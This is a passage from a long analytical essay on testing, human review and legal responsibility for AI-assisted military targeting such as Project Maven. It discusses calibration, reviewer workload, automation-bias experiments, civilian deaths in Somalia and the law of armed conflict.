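A test result applies to the version that testers ran. If a programmer changes TATR's rule about aircraft in the open, testers can trace which other rules use its conclusion and rerun only the cases the change could affect. Retraining can change a learned model's score for any picture, so testers can't skip cases just because they seem unrelated to the update.

Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles with one Army corps. To support a claim that each new version's failure rate is under 0.1 per cent, testers would need 3,000 clean trials every 90 days, or about 33 a day. They could rerun old recorded images in minutes, but these become less useful as developers see which ones the model got wrong and train it to correct them. A clean result then shows mainly that developers fixed those errors. Some of the 3,000 images therefore have to be new for each version,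 and someone has to label them.

Testers also need to give a language model the same prompt many times, because its answers vary between runs. If a model drafts an unlawful plan once in 50 runs, a tester who enters each prompt once may easily miss it.

### Checking stated probabilities

When a program gives a probability, testers can check its calibration. They group cases by the probability the program gave and count how many turned out to be true. In this invented example, a model has scored 1,000 vehicles and patrols have then found out what each one was:

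| Stated probability that the vehicle is military | Vehicles | Actually military | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 66 | 11% |
| 50% | 300 | 144 | 48% |
| 90% | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The model is well calibrated in the first two groups but badly overconfident in the third, where an officer is most likely to act. A single overall figure would hide this, because the stated probabilities imply 300 military vehicles in total, close to the 275 that the patrols found.

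Engineers can correct the display so that it shows 65 per cent instead of 90. The correction holds until the model, the place or the enemy's behaviour changes. The 65 per cent figure is also uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, because the group contains only 100 vehicles.

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave each of these vehicles a probability of 27.5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but officers couldn't use it to tell a military truck from a bus.

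Testers can make the same table for a rule-based program if it gives probabilities and enough cases exist. The developers of the 1980s rule for predicting a nuclear, biological or chemical attack cited no past cases, so testers would have no data for the table.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that software not state a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. It could instead report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of the cases with the same indicators. This is better because a commander can ask which cases they were. Showing the number of cases would be better still, since nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

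### The Pentagon's test guidance

The Pentagon's test guidance for learned models is spread over several documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software. The pathway's core instructions require each programme to write a test strategy, and the department's general test policy emphasizes automated tests that can run again after every change.

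The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) gives more specific advice on how to set performance criteria for a system whose behaviour varies, and how to map the conditions in which the system works. But this advice is supplementary, and Lugo and Davis warn that a programme office that overlooks it may test a learned model as if it were ordinary software.

To find the gaps, Lugo and Davis invented two programmes and took both through the planning stage on paper. One was a learned model that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other was a conventional program that calculated fuel-efficient flight routes. For each of five concerns, they rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. The targeting model's results were:

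| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI advice is outside the core instructions |
| Training data | Partial | No minimum requirements for recording where data came from, how good the labels are or which version developers used |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, parameters and software |
| Updates | Partial | No standard level of decline that triggers retraining or a new approval |
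| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review before development begins |

For the flight planner, they judged the existing guidance generally sufficient on all five. They propose a separate route for AI within the pathway, with its own required documents.

For testing, the most important weakness concerns updates. Lugo and Davis think a team might treat a major change to a model as a routine software update and skip the tests it needs. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office supports contracts that require continued monitoring and set performance standards for new versions, but it doesn't specify how much worse a model has to get before someone must act.

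Lugo and Davis were right to include a conventional program, because most studies of AI procurement have nothing to compare AI with. But their two programs differ in the consequences of an error as well as in method. A bad flight route wastes fuel, and a dispatcher can check it against the weather and the aircraft's range, whereas a bad target recommendation can kill people. A rule-based targeting aid such as TATR would have been a fairer comparison, and they might well have found equally little guidance on human oversight for it.

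They also assume that the flight planner's data is sound because it comes from official sources with designated owners. The military's record of the Minab school also came from such a source, so a conventional program can need more checks on its data than their comparison suggests.

Of the two, only the one with experience of defence acquisition assigned the ratings, so another expert might have drawn the line between "explicit" and "partial" elsewhere. The study also covers only what the documents require. In practice, programme offices may test far more than the guidance requires, or ignore it when they are hurried.

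### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees how the armed services test weapon systems in realistic conditions. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). The memo projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

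The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the testing office's authorized civilian posts, including front-office staff, as 89 in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026. Defense News gives a higher starting figure, 126. The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026.

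GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Officers who assess individual programmes said they had more programmes to cover than before, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. These officers have an interest in a larger staff, but someone without the relevant expertise seems unlikely to notice that a test left out snow or counted the same truck 30 times.

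The order also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses received notice to stop all work for the office. The institute manages the office's store of test data, and GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to that data for about two months. Old test results are particularly useful for learned models, because testers need them to see whether a new version has become worse at something.

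This office's list covers weapon programmes in general. A much smaller office oversees the military's responsible use of AI. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to another GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

CDAO, which wrote the AI test advice, also became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name changes no existing regulation. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now listed only its two top officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was in charge of the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that several senior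 posts were empty. A tester who finds a fault in Maven needs to know who can order a correction, although people inside the department may know this even if the public doesn't.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Records of real use can reveal failures that tests miss. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi recounts that the attack killed two men and that their friend Barakat, a farm worker, lost his right arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

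This would count as a success in a test of detection, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was judging the vehicle to be a threat. A detector can pass 3,000 trials with trucks and buses without anyone testing how commanders respond to what it finds.

Shabibi, working with Airwars, also looked at what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived. Airwars has tracked reported US strikes there since 2007, including ones the US hasn't acknowledged. The study compared the two years before December 2017, when Maven came into use at an airbase in Somalia, with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

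| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Reported US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

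The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in four.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes made at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and deaths without new software.

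Later strike numbers also suggest that policy had a large effect. Common Dreams cites counts of 63 strikes in 2019 under Trump and only 51 in all four years under Joe Biden, although the military was expanding Maven during Biden's presidency. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first models because of false alarms, which is another reason to doubt that Maven caused much of the rise there. However, one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, so its developers would have hoped for an increase in strikes.

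The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars publishes minimum and maximum estimates because its sources often disagree, and the study uses the minimum. The military's own figures are far lower, and using them would leave almost nothing to compare. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars estimated that US forces had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the official count was two.

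To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, or compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven hadn't yet arrived. Iraq and Syria wouldn't work because Maven reached them in the same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's role in civilian deaths. Palantir responded to the study by saying that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but outsiders can't check that claim either, because of the same secrecy.

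## How people review machine recommendations

Testing estimates how often a system is wrong, but it doesn't show which individual recommendations are wrong during use. Militaries rely on human reviewers to find those. How well reviewers do this depends on what they see, what other evidence they can get, how much time they have, and what consequences they face for rejecting a recommendation.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that a person's presence or formal veto isn't enough to make control meaningful. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a reviewer needs both the understanding to notice a problem and the power to act on it. An analyst who spots a playground in an image may have no authority to pause the strike, while the commander who could cancel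 it may see only a set of coordinates. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed review can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't do so.

### Disputing a premise or doubting a score

A rule trace gives the reviewer something specific to dispute. If the invented airfield program recommends bombing Alder's fuel tanks, its trace includes the premise that Alder's fuel supports only 80 flights a day. The officer can phone an analyst and ask whether that is still true. If it isn't, the officer knows that the recommendation no longer holds and can look for others that used the same figure.

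Suppose instead that an image detector gives a vehicle a score of 0.83 for "missile launcher". The officer can accept the score or look for other evidence, such as a picture from another angle or a report from a nearby unit. If the vehicle turns out to be a crane, the officer has corrected one mistake but still doesn't know what caused the model's error. The same list may include other cranes or other vehicles parked on gravel, and the score doesn't help the officer find them.

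In both cases the reviewer needs a source outside the system. A trace can show that a program relied on a fuel figure, but not that the figure is out of date, as the Minab entry was.

Reviewers can also misjudge a recommendation that combines many separate outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that was correct on 95 per cent of individual images but needed up to 30 images to cover one item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on an item that needs 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. A reviewer who has heard only that the system is "95 per cent accurate" would be too ready to accept its result for a whole item.

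### Review time and the cost of rejecting

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One person reviewing that many targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each. Giving each target the same time with 12-hour shifts would take forty people.

*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the targets came from a long-standing list. Early checks save time on the day of a strike, but they can't catch later changes.

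CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the pace before Maven was about a tenth of this. At that pace, the same twenty reviewers would have nearly five hours for each target. Klonowska said at the session Woodcock recorded that people use a decision aid very differently depending on whether they have one hour or five. So when software speeds up the rest of the targeting process, a military that wants to keep the same quality of review has to add reviewers or approve fewer targets.

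An average time per target also doesn't show that rejecting a target can take longer than approving one. Suppose approving a target takes 15 minutes, while rejecting one takes an hour because the reviewer has to find other evidence and write a justification. Twenty reviewers have 28,800 minutes in a day. Approving all 1,000 targets would take 15,000 minutes, and each rejection adds 45 minutes, so the team has time for about 300 rejections. If 400 targets are wrong, the reviewers can't reject them all, even if they recognize every one.

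A military could make rejection the quick option by letting a reviewer pause a target with one click and requiring someone else to justify putting it back. But a paused target may be a real launcher that fires in the meantime.

### How many errors a good review removes

In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the lower threshold produced 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms. Suppose reviewers reject 90 per cent of the false alarms and keep every correct flag. About 140 flags remain, of which about 50 are false, so the share that are correct rises from 15 per cent to about 64 per cent.

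That is a big improvement, and few real reviewers would do so well. But more than a third of the approved targets are still civilian vehicles. To reduce that share to about one in twenty, reviewers would have to reject 99 per cent of the false alarms.

A second team that also rejected 90 per cent of false targets would leave only 5, if its mistakes were independent of the first team's. But as with the model and the no-strike list, two teams checking the same data would miss many of the same cases. A second team would be much more useful if it had a different source, such as someone who can see the road.

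### Experiments on following bad advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses case studies of Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence to argue that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes. Case studies of accidents can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out the occasions when someone caught the error. Experiments can measure how often people make such mistakes, though usually on an artificial task.

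*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

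Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute the peak to people's tendency to be overconfident about a subject when they know a little about it.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers more often than people with perfect scores, which is sensible if they knew they were bad at the task. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

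In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison included only advice from the AI and only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

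| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all these rounds in which people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is more relevant to review, because in about half of the rounds the advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. Its figures are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it.

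This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't show that their training caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the public in nine countries in 2022 and the cadets in one country three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't establish the cause.

The design may also make both groups look more careful than they would be at work. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst with a list of flagged targets sees the machine's answer first. The measure leaves out people whose first answer was wrong and who kept it because the AI agreed with them.

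Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the public's answers. In this experiment the "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often as the rest, so the cadets were trusting a label, although Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. Trusting a label is a good habit only if the military labels its systems honestly. The Patriot crews in Iraq had also learned to trust their software.

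The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Bloomberg's sources said that in the Minab case, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to detect stale intelligence by itself. If so, they made an error of omission, and the experiment doesn't show how well the cadets would have avoided an error of that kind.

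More reliable software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example. The crew did ignore correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but Kahn and colleagues wrongly state that Aegis identified it as a civilian airliner, which the system could not do.

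They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. Both rates are probably much too high, because the researchers counted people who didn't change their answer after correct advice, which seems to include people who already had the right answer. They counted 229 such cases in the cadets' 516 rounds. If the advice was correct in about 258 of those rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, even though they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft without help. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet and the AI probably agreed.

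Aversion still matters in practice. The analysts in Somalia who stopped using Maven's first models had good reason, but anyone who ignores all 585 flags in the vehicle example also ignores the 90 correct ones. A reviewer who has learned to dismiss a noisy detector may also dismiss its correct warning that a civilian is near the target.

### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for both errors, because they expect a reviewer who knows the reasons to be able to tell good advice from bad. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led from the US Army's research laboratory. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw a written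 explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, which would be a serious drawback for a reviewer with little time.

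Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depends on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent working alone, 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after they saw an explanation, but only the explanation raised their confidence.

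Two further studies, with 100 and 80 people, compared kinds of support when the AI was right 60 per cent of the time:

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers that people accepted | Wrong AI answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
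| Logic questions | Written explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The differences for the visual puzzles could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. For the logic questions, explanations clearly helped, raising overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. A likely reason is that a logic question contains all the evidence a reader needs to check each step of the explanation. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

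None of these studies used a rule trace. The logic questions are the closest comparison, because an officer can check a trace in much the same way, one premise at a time. Results on those questions suggest that a trace would help an officer who can verify its premises, but they don't show how well officers would check them in a headquarters at night.

Showing reviewers what a system concludes from each of its sources may also mislead them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Even so, participants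 who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

In military systems, agreement between independent sources is often good evidence, so a reviewer who sees two confirmations needs to know where each came from.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The explanations that Mishra and colleagues tested improved accuracy, but their paper cites a review that combined earlier experiments and found that explanations added no benefit beyond the AI's prediction alone. Other research they cite suggests that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim for themselves.

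*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch defence researcher on the panel that Woodcock recorded, suggested a remedy of the first kind. The software would show the advantages and drawbacks of several actions instead of only the one it rates highest. The reviewer could then weigh the options, but would have more to read.

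### Is last-minute approval only nominal?

Many critics think approval just before a strike is often a formality. Davison warned at the same panel that a person could become a "rubber stamp" for decisions to kill. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, who fears that people will rely too much on the system and fail to double-check it. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

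*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) supports this view with a near miss during the war with Iran. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, which an analyst had written with help from AI, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It came from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

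Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was found. Without those details, the incident could equally be careless intelligence work. Someone discovered the mistake before the boarding, so the incident is also weak evidence that later checks can work.

The evidence from Gaza is disputed too. Keating cites +972 Magazine's report that Israeli personnel often acted as a rubber stamp for Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, the most important decision was the choice of confidence threshold, which commanders made before any reviewer saw a name.

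### Control by design

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that people should control these systems mainly through their design. Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after a report has linked one to a threat. They have to judge whether it is the threat from its movements, its timing and what is normal in the area. Santoro reasons that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Santoro also doubts that a tired operator would do better than a model in a situation new to both.

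Santoro proposes that senior people decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, instead of overruling individual decisions.

The vehicle example supports Santoro on the value of early decisions. Raising the threshold removes as many false alarms as reviewers who reject 90 per cent of them, but it also misses 30 more military vehicles. If the same reviewers then check the shorter list, only about 5 of the 65 remaining targets are false.

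Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in their visual puzzles if a written rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability exceeded the next by a large enough margin, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when the same people decided for themselves. The rule would have accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but it would have corrected only 31.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 per cent when people decided. A military that cares most about avoiding wrongful strikes might therefore prefer to let people decide, despite the lower overall accuracy.

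Santoro's essay offers no data, and its argument is weakest on independent evidence. Santoro assumes an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", but a reviewer who can phone a unit near the van or search the web for a school has more. Cues that developers could in principle build into a model don't help if nobody has built them in. Operators who watch for system-wide failure also depend on individual checks, because they can't tell that false alarms are rising unless someone finds out which alarms were false.

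### Trained reviewers with time and other sources

The institute has also published a case for human judgement, *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), which begins with a 27-hour firefight that Ramos's Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. As the title indicates, people can make fatal mistakes without software. The case for human reviewers is therefore stronger if it rests on the conditions they work in than if it rests on human judgement in general.

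The West Point results fit that case. In the rounds Kahn and colleagues analysed, cadets had a guide to check the advice against, and they rarely switched to a wrong answer. In Cohen and colleagues' studies, results were best on the logic questions, where people could check the reasoning. None of these experiments involved a real strike, an exhausted staff or a commander's overnight deadline, so they show what reviewers can do in good conditions more than what they usually do.

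Gaube and colleagues treat design and approval as separate layers of oversight, and a system may need both. Some people would correct individual outputs in real time, others would monitor the system over weeks and change it, and others would enforce the rules. In the vehicle example, too, combining a higher threshold with careful review removes more errors than either does alone.

They also judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, which can't be measured by counting approvals. A headquarters could measure part of this in an exercise by mixing 50 known civilian sites into a list of 1,000 targets and giving reviewers their usual screens and deadlines. If reviewers caught 45 of the sites, the 90 per cent figure in the calculation above would be realistic. If they caught 10, their approval would be mostly nominal, and the staff could repeat the exercise with more time, another source or fewer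 targets to see which helped most.

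## Who is responsible for a decision based on a probability

If reviewers approve a strike on a civilian site and people die, investigators have to determine whether the attackers broke the law and who should be held responsible. Both are harder to determine when the system gave a score instead of a reason for its recommendation.

### Legal duties behind a recommendation

The law of armed conflict sets the duties of people who plan and approve attacks. Much of its wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States isn't a party to it, but according to Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike, states widely recognize the provisions below as customary law.

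Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Attackers must therefore treat a barracks that became a school ten years ago as a school, even if the target database still lists it as a barracks.

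Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian. What is feasible depends on their time and resources. An air defence crew may have a minute, while the planners of a strike on a fixed building may have months. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout the operation, including after a commander has approved the strike.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Planners make this judgment before the attack, so it depends on how well they have checked the target.

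Finally, the protocol includes a presumption of civilian status. If attackers doubt whether a school or another normally civilian object is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it isn't. A similar rule applies to people.

A hidden probability can affect several of these judgements at once. Suppose a program gives a building a 90 per cent chance of being an empty military warehouse and a 10 per cent chance of being a school with 150 people inside. A planner who sees only the word "warehouse" will expect no civilian deaths, although the probabilities imply an average of 15 (0.1 × 150). A one-in-ten chance that the building is a school is also a reason to check it before using that average in the proportionality assessment.

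### When a score leaves "doubt"

Additional Protocol I doesn't define doubt as a percentage. If any score below 100 per cent counted as doubt, armies could attack almost nothing. The United States allows an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, but a commander still has to decide whether a score of 83 per cent makes that belief reasonable.

A general could forbid attacks on anything that scores below 0.95. This might be a useful minimum, and an inspector could easily check whether people followed it. But it wouldn't settle the legal question, partly because the score may not match how often the system is right. In the earlier calibration example, only 65 per cent of the vehicles given a 90 per cent probability of being military actually were.

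Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show what else people could have checked. Suppose a missile launcher and a building both score 0.95. The launcher is about to fire and nobody can get another picture in time. The building has stood in the same place for decades, and a web search would take two minutes. Attacking the launcher may be reasonable, while attacking the building without the search probably isn't, because the search is feasible.

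A high probability can also come entirely from the group a person belongs to. Suppose an intelligence service knows that 95 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, but not which 95. Each man then has a 95 per cent chance of being a fighter, so the general's rule would permit attacks on all 100, including the five civilians. Similarly, a model that scores people from their phone records gives a high score to a person whose records resemble those of known militants. Supporters of a fixed number can fairly reply that soldiers also judge people by experience of similar cases. But soldiers who have time can look for facts about the particular man, and the duty to verify requires them to when feasible.

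Written rules don't remove uncertainty either. A result of "military" with no number may be just as uncertain as one displayed with 0.83. The outdated entry for the Minab school was a label with no probability, and a planner can't tell from such a label how likely it is to be wrong.

### Responsibility along the chain

Suppose a detector flags a bus in a traffic jam as military, as the small invented model did, and a strike kills the passengers. Several people contributed, and each could be at fault or not depending on what they knew and could have done:

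| Person | What they did | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Labelled pictures of military and civilian vehicles | They labelled carelessly or ignored the instructions |
| Developer | Trained the model on few pictures of buses in traffic | They knew the army would use it in a city |
| Tester | Measured its errors on open roads | They cleared it for city use anyway |
| Commander | Set the threshold at 0.7 to catch more vehicles | They never asked how many civilian vehicles it would flag |
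| Reviewer | Approved the flag after a minute | They had another source and time to use it, but didn't |
| Operator | Fired at the coordinates | They could see passengers and still had time to stop |

A rule-based program has a rule author instead of a labeller and a developer. If the author wrote "treat a vehicle as military if three others are within 50 metres", they chose a bad criterion, and whoever approved it could have read it. Nobody chose the learned model's criterion. Even if every label was correct and every test was run honestly, the bus would still have scored above 0.7 because of what the training pictures left out.

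A commander who sets a threshold is deciding on a rate of error, not on any one target. If each target has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a list of 1,000 contains no wrong target is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. The commander can correctly believe that each target is 99 per cent likely to be lawful and still be almost certain that the list includes civilians.

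This could matter in a criminal trial. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The law is unsettled on whether a commander who is nearly certain that a target list includes civilians, but cannot identify them, has intent towards those civilians. Any large bombing campaign raises the same problem, but a measured error rate makes it harder for a commander to deny having known. A military could therefore be tempted not to measure the rate, though skipping a feasible measurement might breach the duty to verify.

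### What investigators can reconstruct

After an error in a rule-based system, investigators can follow the trace back to the faulty rule. If the developers kept a log of changes, investigators can also find out who wrote and approved the rule. They can then correct it and rerun old cases to list every other recommendation it affected. If the rule was sound but a fact was wrong, the trace leads them to where the fact was entered, and they need to know who entered it and from what source.

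With a learned model, investigators can run the stored picture through the stored version of the model and confirm, for example, that the bus scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.7. Explaining the score takes more work. If they suspect that pictures of military convoys taught the model to react to neighbouring vehicles, they can have the developers remove those pictures and retrain it. Training usually starts from random parameters, so a single retrained model proves little. If the bus scores below 0.7 in nine of ten retrained models, the convoy pictures probably contributed, though that wouldn't show that anyone was wrong to include them.

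These investigations depend on records that the military has to keep before anything goes wrong:

| What investigators need to know | Rule-based system | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| What went in | The facts, with their sources and dates | The image or other data; for a language model, the full prompt and any retrieved documents |
| How it produced the output | The rule trace and the version of the rules | The exact parameters and software, plus the output itself and any random draws |
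| Where the criterion came from | The author, source and approver of each rule | The training data, the labelling instructions and the reasons for choosing that data |
| Who accepted the risk of error | The approver of each cut-off | The person who set the threshold, and the error rates they saw |
| What people did with the output | What the screen showed, other sources they opened, warnings they dismissed and the time they took | The same |

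Keeping records for the learned model takes more storage and more discipline than for the rule-based system. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's software procedure doesn't require most of these records. Investigators may therefore depend on whatever the supplier happened to keep.

The last row of the table matters equally for both kinds of system. The *Vincennes* inquiry had no such record for the captain or the air defence adviser, which left its main question open. An inquiry also needs evidence from outside the software. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, recommends examining mission records, video, and the weapon's explosive yield and fuse setting, whether classified or not.

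### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that complete records would still leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which can be put in four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends partly on what it has learned, so its makers and users can't always predict it.
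3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. It isn't fair to hold anyone responsible for those things.

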